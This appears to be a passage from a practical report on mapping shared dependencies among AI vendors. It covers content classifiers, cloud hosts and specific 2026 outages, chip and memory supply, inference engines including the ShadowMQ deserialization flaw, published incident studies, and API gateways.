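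Researchers will also lose a shared measuring tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and nobody will be able to rerun those measurements once it closes. The team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can at least compare new tools with it. A vendor that runs its own copy of Llama Guard doesn't face this kind of shutdown.

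### What to ask about classifiers

The buyer should ask each vendor which classifiers screen its product's inputs and outputs, which versions it uses and who runs them. It should also ask whether the product blocks requests or lets them through if a classifier stops responding. The vendor's subprocessor list may name a moderation service that receives customers' text. With the vendors' permission, the buyer can send both products the same harmless but unusual requests and compare the refusals. Matching refusals suggest a common filter, though two models can also refuse the same request without sharing a filter.

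Vendors can't vouch for every classifier that affects their products, because model providers often run their own alongside their models. Waibl and colleagues had to leave Anthropic's classifiers out of their comparison because Anthropic doesn't offer them separately. Two products that use Claude may therefore share a filter that neither vendor chose and that neither can inspect or switch off.

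## Tracing clouds, data centres and networks

Products that use unrelated models can stop working at the same time if the models run in the same data centre. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing power at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. From then on, an organisation that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup relied on SpaceX's Memphis operations for at least part of both.

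### Where to look for a host

The vendor's subprocessor list is again the first document to read, this time to find the companies that supply machines. It often gives the country where each company handles data, but seldom the data centre.

Status pages, where vendors report faults, can reveal more. A buyer should read at least a year of past entries, because vendors sometimes name a supplier when explaining a fault. During an outage in September 2026, Cursor told its users that "an upstream Anthropic issue" was causing errors and listed five Claude models, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026).

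Cloud marketplaces show where a customer can buy a model. Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude is available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. A listing doesn't prove that the model runs on that cloud, because a marketplace can handle billing and forward requests elsewhere. The buyer should ask whose machines process its requests, and in which region.

Companies also describe their hosts to investors. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, which makes it better evidence than a press release. An S-1 can show which hosts a company pays and how much it has promised them, but not where a particular customer's request goes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is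 marked on its cover as incomplete and subject to change. Anthropic has since amended it, so an auditor should note the date of the version used.

A technician can also look up the product's web address in DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The result often shows that requests go first to Cloudflare or a large cloud company, but the model may run somewhere else.

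### Identifying a host the vendor won't name

Post-mortems, the reports that companies publish after an outage, can identify a host even when the vendor doesn't name it. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its API (which lets other companies' software use its models) had errors for several hours. OpenAI blamed "an infrastructure provider", whose maintenance system had extended routine work to too many network devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region.

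OpenAI's errors began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. According to Petri's *Microsoft*, Microsoft said an outage in Azure's West US region began in the same minute and had the same cause, a software bug that added extra devices to a maintenance job, which removed network routes. Microsoft is therefore almost certainly the unnamed provider. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) points out that the maintenance was a repair to an optical device that engineers considered a reliability risk.

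The two reports also show how a fault in one region can spread. After the network began to recover, Microsoft's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks switched on in other regions and dropped legitimate traffic. OpenAI's services did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m., almost seven hours after the first errors.

Customers could learn very little of this at the time. BTW Media recorded that OpenAI opened its status entry at 15:36 UTC, 52 minutes after the errors began. OpenAI took another 72 minutes to mention an outside provider, which it didn't name. Barua, in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, found that other online services that failed because of the Azure outage varied widely in how long they took to acknowledge a problem. An auditor who compares outages should use the start times in final post-mortems, or the organisation's own records of failed requests, because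 the time a vendor opened its status entry can be off by an hour.

### Who hosts Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, and also uses Google's chips. It rents Colossus 1, a Memphis site with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Data Center Richness' *Anthropic's AI Capacity Breakthrough*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month and cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok. Links to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow, and the site mixed several generations of chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, also names Nscale and Lambda, two smaller hosts listed in the S-1.

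The evidence for OpenAI is more scattered. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, and the July outage shows that OpenAI's products rely on Azure too. A buyer with contracts with both OpenAI and Microsoft may therefore depend on Azure through each. In 2025 OpenAI also announced computing agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon.

| Provider | Host | Public evidence | What the evidence supports |
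|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Anthropic's own announcements; Claude on Bedrock | Training and serving |
| Anthropic | Google | Anthropic's own announcements; Claude on Vertex AI | Training and serving, with more capacity from 2027 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Spending commitment in the S-1; Claude on Foundry | Sales through Microsoft; the buyer should ask where requests run |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Rental of Colossus 1 | Serving, especially for subscribers |
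| Anthropic | Nscale, Lambda | Contracts in the S-1 | A contract only |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Matching post-mortems from July 2026 | Serving |
| OpenAI | Amazon | 2025 agreement; ChatGPT disrupted by an Amazon outage in October 2025 | Some dependence, perhaps through another supplier |
| OpenAI | Google | OpenAI's models on Google's cloud | Sales through Google; the buyer should ask where requests run |
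| OpenAI | Oracle, CoreWeave | 2025 agreements | A contract only |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear under both providers. Each cloud company has data centres in many places, so Claude and ChatGPT don't necessarily share a building. A buyer who wants to use each as a backup for the other therefore has to ask which regions they run in, as well as which companies host them.

### Capacity that can answer a request today

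A contract for computing power may be for machines that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, come to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that, about 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Sean explains that Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic's large April 2026 agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom starts supplying computing power in 2027, so it could not have helped in any outage this year.

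Published totals differ because they count different things. Kahn, writing on the day of the original filing, gave at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Forlini (2026) gave another total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* and reported that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. None of these totals measures how many machines are serving customers now.

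Working machines may already be in use for something else. Training a model and serving it (answering customers' requests) both need many accelerators. A failure at a training site may delay the next model without interrupting current products, whereas customers notice a failure at a serving site within seconds.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, Kahn reports. Only about a fifth of that total went on answering requests, so a host with an enormous contract may matter less to customers this month than a host with a smaller one. Colossus 1 is a smaller host that matters a great deal to customers, because Anthropic said it would directly improve capacity for Claude's Pro and Max subscribers.

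Using several hosts also protects a provider only if the hosts have spare capacity. Suppose a provider spreads its requests evenly over three hosts, each running at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other two would have to run at 120% to handle every request, so the provider must turn away about one in six. It is worth asking a vendor which hosts handled its requests last month, and whether the others could carry the full load if the largest one stopped.

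### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half on the morning of 3 September 2026. The timeline below combines Anthropic's status updates, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), with times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

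| Time (UTC) | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about 13:23 | Claude | Errors begin on several models |
| 13:30 | Grok | Outages begin on the web, in mobile apps and in the API |
| 13:41 | Claude | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT | A routing error starts to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | ChatGPT | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:25 | Claude | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have problems |
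| 16:16 | Claude | The outage ends |
| 16:55 | ChatGPT | OpenAI declares the incident resolved |
| shortly after 17:00 | Grok | Traffic returns to normal |

For at least 34 minutes, then, all three services were failing for some users. Duke University lost access to both Claude and OpenAI's services that day, according to a notice from its computing office, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). Cursor, an Anthropic customer, had errors for more than two hours.

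The first reports found no common cause. CircleID wrote the same day that nobody had demonstrated a shared upstream failure, and Tauschek wrote that there was no public evidence of one. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, the most obvious candidates, had reported no large outage. Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue". These reports were accurate about what was public, but the companies had published very little.

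SpaceX's AI division then confirmed that a computing centre in Memphis had failed. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). A week later, 杨 wrote in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information, that construction work had accidentally hit a power line. According to that article, SpaceX said the failure took some Grok models offline and affected companies that rent its computing power, including Anthropic and Google.

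The Memphis failure is therefore the most likely cause of Claude's outage. Anthropic was known to rent there, the two services failed within minutes of each other, and the landlord reportedly named Anthropic. Claude's first errors came about seven minutes before Grok's, which seems odd if the failure began in Grok's own data centre, but status page times are too imprecise to establish the order. Anthropic's public statements that day neither confirmed nor ruled out Memphis as the cause.

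Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, as one would expect of a company with other hosts. Anthropic's list of the models with errors, which it called exhaustive, included no Sonnet or Haiku model. A product that could fall back to one of these smaller Claude models may have kept working without switching providers.

The exact component that Claude and Grok shared is less clear. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so Grok was presumably running elsewhere in SpaceX's Memphis operations. If so, the two services shared a power supply but not a building, and a buyer comparing street addresses would have missed the link.

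OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's outage to a routing error that began 73 minutes after Grok failed, and nothing public connects the outage to Memphis. The overlap may have been a coincidence. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* mentions another theory, that people locked out of Claude and Grok crowded onto ChatGPT.

Google's part is the hardest to assess. Users complained about Gemini, and outside monitoring recorded failures from about 14:45 to 15:15, but Google's public service history has no incident for that day. Google may have been using its rented machines in Memphis for something other than serving Gemini users. The Gemini failures began more than an hour after the Memphis failure and lasted about half an hour, so they are weak evidence of a link.

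On the evidence now available, the map should link Claude and Grok, but should not link either to ChatGPT until somebody finds a shared component. An auditor who relied on the first day's reports would have recorded no shared dependency among the three services, and one who relied on the timing alone would have linked all three.

The Memphis sites also seem to have been unusually fragile. According to 杨, SpaceX opened its first two data centres there with a small fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one faulty part could stop a whole cluster. New managers are adding spare power and cooling, and are doing more testing before each opening. Buyers should ask how a host's site has performed as well as who owns it.

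### When another region doesn't help

Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions so that a fire or power cut in one won't stop the others. A vendor that runs its product in two regions can survive the loss of either one, provided the regions don't share anything important. But they often share a control plane, the software that configures machines, checks permissions and directs traffic. If it fails, the machines that run the product may be healthy but unreachable or unable to restart.

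Tauschek summarises three large outages of 2025, each of which began in a component of this kind.

| Outage | What failed first | Duration | AI services known to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | The layer that checks requests against customers' quotas | About 3 hours | Cloudflare's Workers AI |
| Amazon (AWS), October 2025 | Automatic management of DNS records for a database in Northern Virginia | More than 14 hours | ChatGPT |
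| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file used to detect bots | About 3 hours for the worst part | ChatGPT and Claude |

In Google's case, someone updated a quota policy that contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and it triggered a bug that made many services return errors. Running in several Google regions did not protect customers, because every region received the same faulty policy.

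Some Cloudflare services then failed because one of its storage services relied on an outside supplier that went down with Google Cloud. This impaired Workers AI, on which customers run AI models, for two hours and 28 minutes, though Cloudflare's core delivery network stayed up. A company that used Google's cloud for one AI product and Workers AI for its backup could have lost both, and it could not have found the shared dependency in its own contracts.

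The Amazon outage started in a single region. Two automated processes acted in the wrong order and left an empty DNS record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs could no longer find the database, and soon Amazon couldn't reliably start new servers or check identities in that region. Problems continued after the record was repaired because a backlog of work had built up. Tauschek names ChatGPT among the services disrupted, but not Claude or Gemini. This is only weak evidence that those two stayed up, because he gives examples rather than a full list.

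Cloudflare's November outage, like Google's, was worldwide because the company had sent the faulty file to its whole network. Published accounts of all three outages concentrate on the services that failed. To find out which services kept running, an auditor has to check their status pages for the same hours. This is useful because a product that kept running through a host's outage probably has another way to operate.

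Faults confined to AI services can also cross regions. In March 2026, a problem with GPT-5.2 reduced its availability in seven Azure regions for about 20 hours, according to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history*. Microsoft Azure reported that in May the Azure OpenAI service had errors in several regions for more than seven hours because the system that distributes requests among machines ran short of memory. It also reported a networking problem on 30 September, when customers in several regions had trouble managing Azure's network gateways and firewalls, and some gateways could not fetch their settings from the control plane.

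Login is another shared component that buyers tend to overlook. In one incident OpenAI described, a configuration change stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, and logins failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. A buyer who counted these as three separate products would have lost access to all of them. An organisation may also have created a similar weakness itself if its staff sign in to every AI product through one company account, because a fault in that login system would lock them out of both the main product and its backup.

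DNS needs the same check, because users can't reach a working service if they can't look up its address. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected the network that links Meta's data centres, and Meta's DNS servers then became unreachable from the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down, as did the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair. In 2017, a storage outage at Amazon similarly disabled the console for the company's own status dashboard. An organisation should therefore keep its emergency contacts and instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the products they cover.

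Tauschek notes that Netflix stayed available during the 2017 Amazon outage because its engineers had built it to tolerate the loss of components. To find out whether a vendor has done the same, a buyer can ask whether the product can start in a second region while the first region's control plane is down, and when the vendor last tried it.

### How often providers fail together by chance

Outages at large AI providers are common enough that some will overlap without any shared cause. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* counted 24 incidents at Anthropic that month, lasting about 88.8 hours in total, and 14 at OpenAI, lasting about 44.8 hours. Anthropic therefore had an incident open about 12% of the time and OpenAI about 6%. If the two providers' incidents were independent, both would have had one open at the same time for more than five hours, and about three pairs of incidents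 would have overlapped.

Most of those incidents were minor. Uptime figures, which companies publish as the share of time a service was available, give a very different result. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reported 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website over the 90 days up to the September outages, or roughly eight and 13 hours of downtime. Independent failures on that scale would overlap for less than three minutes in 90 days. The two services' outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes on 3 September alone.

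An overlap twelve times longer than expected doesn't prove a common cause. People looked at those 90 days because of what happened at the end of them, and a period chosen that way will always look suspicious. Uptime percentages may also give partial outages less weight, while the 34-minute figure counts them in full. So the expected overlap between the same two companies is a few minutes a quarter or several hours a month, depending on which definition of "down" is used.

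Both calculations also assume that failures are equally likely at any hour. In IsDown's data, failures peaked on Wednesday for Anthropic and Thursday for OpenAI. One month of data is too little to establish a pattern. But if both companies tend to fail in the middle of the working week, when customers are busiest and engineers are making changes, their outages will coincide more often than calculated, even if they share no suppliers.

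Timing is still useful as a lead. The July outages at OpenAI and Microsoft began in the same minute, and the two companies described the same unusual cause. In September, ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Grok, with a different explanation. An auditor should treat a match like July's as strong evidence of a link and one like September's as a reason to ask OpenAI about a possible link. Repeated overlaps between the same two products also deserve an explanation, regardless of what is in the vendors' documents.

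Overlapping outages count towards a buyer's downtime estimate whether or not they had a common cause, since staff had no working product either way. But the cause affects what the buyer can do next, because moving to a vendor with a different host would remove the link between Claude and Grok but would not prevent coincidental overlaps.

### One model on three clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so a customer can arrange to reach the same model by more than one route, which can be good protection against an outage. On 26 and 27 March 2026, a network fault in Anthropic's infrastructure disrupted two Claude models for almost ten hours, until Anthropic moved the work to healthy machines, according to a copy of its status report, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). A customer that already had a working connection to Claude through another company's machines could have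 switched much sooner.

The second route has to be ready beforehand, with an account, enough capacity and the same version of the model. It must also be separate from the first. If the second route is a marketplace that passes requests on to the machines that have just failed, the customer is paying for a backup that fails too.

Hosting Claude on several clouds does not improve its answers, because every cloud runs the same weights and Claude makes the same mistakes on each. An organisation that wants protection from both outages and errors needs a second model as well as a second host.

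## Accelerators, memory chips and inference software

A vendor can move its product from Amazon's Trainium chips to Google's TPUs and still depend on the same manufacturer, because Taiwan's TSMC makes both. The inference software may also change less than customers expect, since many hosts run the same few free engines. A software fault can stop a product within minutes, whereas buyers might not notice a stoppage at TSMC for months.

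### Where the chips come from

An accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC makes the processors for all four leading American designers, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. TSMC then places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, is needed because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

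The table combines manufacturing details from Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* with the design partners listed in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Accelerator | Designer | Outside design partners | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia | None listed | TSMC 4N and 4NP |
| TPU v7 | Google | Broadcom | TSMC 3 nm |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | Marvell, Alchip | TSMC 5 nm |
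| MI350 | AMD | None listed | TSMC 3 nm |

Published figures for TSMC's market share vary with the definition of the market. Epoch AI puts its share of advanced chip manufacturing, the most relevant measure for accelerators, at about 90%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the revenue of all companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecasts 44% for 2026, using a broader definition that includes companies making their own chips.

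Packaging is also concentrated in Taiwan. Taiwanese companies did about 77% of the packaging of data-centre AI chips in 2024, or 90% excluding the assembly of memory stacks, according to DIGITIMES. A single event in Taiwan could therefore interrupt the supply of all four designers' chips.

In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have moved ahead. The research firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). For buyers, the ranking matters less than having only three suppliers. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the wider memory market from 4% to 10% in a year, but Counterpoint's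 HBM figures don't list it.

Anthropic says that its use of three kinds of chip makes Claude more resilient, and AMD has announced that Anthropic will add up to two gigawatts of AMD GPUs. This variety helps if one chip design has a fault or Anthropic has a dispute with one designer, but it doesn't help much if production stops at TSMC or memory is in short supply.

Many companies use fewer kinds of chips than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in TPUs, while Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have relied mainly on Nvidia. A product hosted by Microsoft and another hosted by Oracle therefore probably both run on Nvidia chips, so a customer buying both should ask which chips serve each one.

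### Slow failures and the memory shortage

Accelerators already in a data centre keep running even if their manufacturer stops making new ones. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packages it about eight weeks before shipping. So if TSMC stopped making processors today, deliveries of new accelerators would begin to fall in about four months.

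Export rules also work slowly. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls effectively closed that market. Customers could keep using the memory they had already installed.

The memory shortage of 2026 has been building for more than a year. Epoch AI found that the four American designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. They were making more accelerators, and each new one needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the earlier H200. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the bottleneck to last through 2027.

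The shortage also affects DRAM, the category of working memory that includes HBM. According to Counterpoint, the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly five times its size a year earlier. In the third quarter, revenue rose another 24.5% to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that American cloud companies had already negotiated multi-year supply contracts but ordered still more server memory, which pushed prices up. TrendForce expects average DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise a further 15–20% in the fourth quarter. It expects a smaller rise than in the third quarter partly because long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases.

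A shortage like this affects every AI provider, but customers are more likely to see higher prices and tighter usage limits than an outage. It can also make customers' backups less reliable, because providers that can't buy enough machines have less spare capacity to take on a rival's customers when that rival fails. An organisation that relies on a second vendor should ask whether its contract reserves capacity or only allows it to send requests.

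Some model providers are securing their own memory supplies. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to an announcement published by GIC (2026), a Singaporean fund that co-led the round. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* reports that Micron also agreed to supply memory to Anthropic for several years, though neither company disclosed how much. Such deals may protect Anthropic's customers but leave less memory for the provider those customers keep as a backup.

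### Sudden failures

A faulty driver or firmware update can immediately disable machines that were working. A driver is the software that lets an operating system control a chip, and firmware is software stored on the device itself. If two hosts install the same faulty Nvidia driver, products on both could crash or return wrong answers within hours of each other. A product running on Google's TPUs would probably be unaffected, because those chips use different drivers.

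It is hard to say how often this happens, because the two studies of AI service incidents discussed below don't list driver or firmware updates as a separate cause. They do include hardware faults, but a worn-out chip usually affects only the machines that depend on it, whereas a bad update can reach thousands of healthy machines.

### What an inference engine does

The inference engine loads the weights, computes answers and manages the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

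The cache can take up a lot of memory. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each token adds two sets of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about half a megabyte:

2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes

A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs about two gigabytes of memory, so seven of them need about as much as the model's weights, which take up 14 gigabytes. Many newer models store less per token, but the engine still has to fit as many conversations as it can without running out of memory.

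Writing software that does this efficiently is difficult, and it needs regular changes to support new models and chips. Many hosts therefore start with an existing engine, such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang, or TensorRT-LLM, which Nvidia publishes for its own GPUs. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, Cursor, Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*. The list doesn't show that all of them use SGLang to answer customers' requests, but it gives buyers a reason to ask. An open-weight model on Google's cloud and another on Microsoft's could be running on the same engine.

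### How one flaw spread by copying

Several of these engines once had nearly the same security flaw because their developers had copied code from one another. The security company Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News covered its findings in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025).

An inference engine often runs as several programs that send messages to one another. In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models, unpacked these messages with pickle, a Python tool that can run commands hidden in the data it unpacks. Llama Stack didn't check who had sent a message, so an attacker who could reach the right network connection could take control of the machine.

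Oligo then searched other engines and found the same unsafe pattern in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The affected SGLang file opened with a note that it had been adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both.

| Project | Status of the fix |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Fixed in May 2025, by making a newer version of the engine the default |
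| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Fixed in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fix when Oligo published |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix when Oligo published |

Oligo describes Meta and Modular as quick to respond, but it doesn't say when it told each project about the flaw, so their response times are unknown. Nvidia and vLLM fixed their versions seven months after Meta did.

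Oligo also found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers, though they were not necessarily all vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated takeovers of TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but its report describes no real attack using the flaw. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising the danger.

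### Whether shared code is safer

Using popular software is arguably worth the shared risk, because more people test it for flaws and its maintainers can fix a problem once for everyone. If a vendor had written a private engine with the same flaw, outside researchers might never have examined it.

ShadowMQ supports only part of this argument. Outside researchers did find the flaw, and most of the projects fixed it. But Meta's fix didn't reach the others automatically, because they had their own versions of the code. When developers copy code instead of using a shared library, each project has to find and repair the flaw separately, and installing one corrected release can't fix them all.

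Automatic updates can also deliver a new fault or an attacker's code to every user at once, as the compromise of the gateway library LiteLLM showed.

In the beta-factor model of outages, joint downtime is roughly βp when common causes dominate. A popular engine that doubles β but halves each product's downtime therefore leaves joint downtime about the same, while making each product more reliable by itself. A buyer shouldn't reject a well-maintained engine only because both its vendors use it, but should be more careful if the second product is meant specifically to protect against a compromise of the first.

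### What two studies of incidents found

Microsoft engineers have published some of the best data on why AI services fail. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and examines the causes of the serious ones in detail.

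| Study | Causes, as a share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' usage 14.1%, operator error 12.7% |

The difference doesn't mean that inference engines became less reliable. Chen and colleagues had no separate category for engines, so they would have counted an engine fault under code, configuration or infrastructure. They also included failures in fine-tuning.

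Most of the engine failures in the 2025 study were load problems. Of these failures, about 40% were timeouts, 29% came from exhausted resources, and only 12% were crashes (about 11 of the study's 156 incidents). Two hosts that use the same engine could share a bug that crashes it, but one host running out of memory doesn't directly affect the other.

Six of the 156 incidents hit more than one endpoint (an address where a deployed model receives requests). If each of the six hit exactly two, there were 162 endpoint failures, and 12 of them, about 7%, came from shared incidents. If β is 0.07, two services that are each down 44 hours a year would be down together for a little over three hours.

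That calculation is only a starting point, because Ranganathan and colleagues don't report how many endpoints each of the six incidents affected, and a share of incidents isn't the same as a share of downtime. Their data also contain no incidents from the two most serious levels on Microsoft's scale, where an outage that stopped many services would normally appear.

In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or more to bring under control, so a backup may have to carry the full load for days, longer than a short test would cover.

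Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, first reported 38.3% of AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. One reason is that an AI service can appear to work while giving bad answers. In 14.5% of the serious incidents, the model returned poor or invalid output, or a content filter malfunctioned. A vendor's uptime figure may not include such failures.

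Both studies cover only Microsoft's services, so agreement between them would be weak evidence about Amazon or Google. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 problems reported by people who ran or fine-tuned DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen models themselves. Incompatible software libraries caused 151 of them, or about 21%. The main causes were similar for all three model families, which suggests that changing the model while keeping the same software leaves many of the same risks. However, these were complaints posted online, and a commercial host would probably catch many of the set-up problems before customers saw them.

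### Why the same weights can give different answers

Two hosts can run identical weights and still return different answers, partly because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and different chips and inference engines add numbers in different orders.

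Such differences usually don't matter, but if two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the engine selects. Every later token depends on that selection, so the rest of the answer may differ too. If one host has quantised the weights, the differences can be larger.

Software faults can do much more damage. Yu and colleagues describe an updated tokenizer that was incompatible with vLLM. The model failed to enter its reasoning mode properly and produced malformed output, although nothing was wrong with its weights. Hardware faults can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues report that faulty GPUs made models produce gibberish.

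Comparing two products that use the same model could reveal a fault like this in one of them. But even unrelated models may both give garbled answers if their hosts install the same faulty version of an inference engine.

### Checking the hardware and software

The buyer should first request a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions. If the vendor or its host runs the model, the list should cover the inference engine and its main libraries. The buyer should also ask for the accelerator type, driver version and weight precision. A vendor that only calls another company's model won't have most of this information, and the model provider may refuse to share it.

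A component list may not reveal copied code. For example, a list that named SGLang in early 2025 might not have mentioned vLLM, even though one contained code from the other. When assessing the risk of compromise, an auditor should therefore treat two engines as related if one is known to have copied code from the other.

Version records should give an engine's version as well as its name, because vLLM's fix for ShadowMQ depended on using the newer version of its engine. They should also include the date of every change. If two products start giving strange answers in the same week, the records can then show whether their hosts had just installed the same update.

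An organisation that runs its own models can install each update on the main product first and on the backup a few days later, so that a faulty update leaves the backup working. Security fixes are harder to schedule because waiting leaves the backup open to a known attack. For these fixes, the organisation can shorten the delay and, in the meantime, block outside access to the connections between the engine's programs. Oligo recommends limiting that access anyway.

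Buyers of hosted products can't control when updates happen, but they can ask whether the host updates its regions in stages and how quickly it can restore the previous version. Microsoft's engineers resolved 15.2% of the incidents in Chen and colleagues' study by undoing a change. In one case, they returned customers in certain regions to an earlier inference engine.

A second engine protects only against faults it doesn't share with the first, so the choice of engine matters. A company that ran vLLM and kept TensorRT-LLM as its backup in early 2025 would have had the ShadowMQ flaw in both. Before relying on either engine, the organisation should give both the same questions and check the answers for garbled text, missing reasoning or a clear fall in accuracy, ignoring small differences in wording.

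## Gateways and routers as a new shared component

An organisation that uses two unrelated models in different clouds can still lose access to both at once if its requests pass through the same gateway. Developers add gateways to manage keys, cut costs, fall back to another model and hide the differences between providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). But a gateway is one more component that can fail, and an attacker who controls it can reach every model behind it.

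### What a gateway does to a request

A program normally reaches a model provider over an encrypted connection that nobody in between can read. To use a gateway, a developer gives the program the gateway's address in place of the provider's, so the encryption now ends at the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the steps that follow:

1. The gateway checks the key that came with the request. This is a key that the gateway's operator issued, not one from a model provider.
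2. It picks a provider account from the ones it manages, often avoiding any that are failing or close to their usage limits.
3. It attaches that account's provider key and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.
4. If the provider doesn't respond, it may try again with a different account or provider.
5. It passes the answer back and records how many tokens the request used.

The gateway can read and change both the request and the answer. The program can't tell whether the answer it receives is the one the provider sent. This matters most for agents, because an answer may contain a tool call, which is an instruction to take an action, such as running a command on the user's computer.

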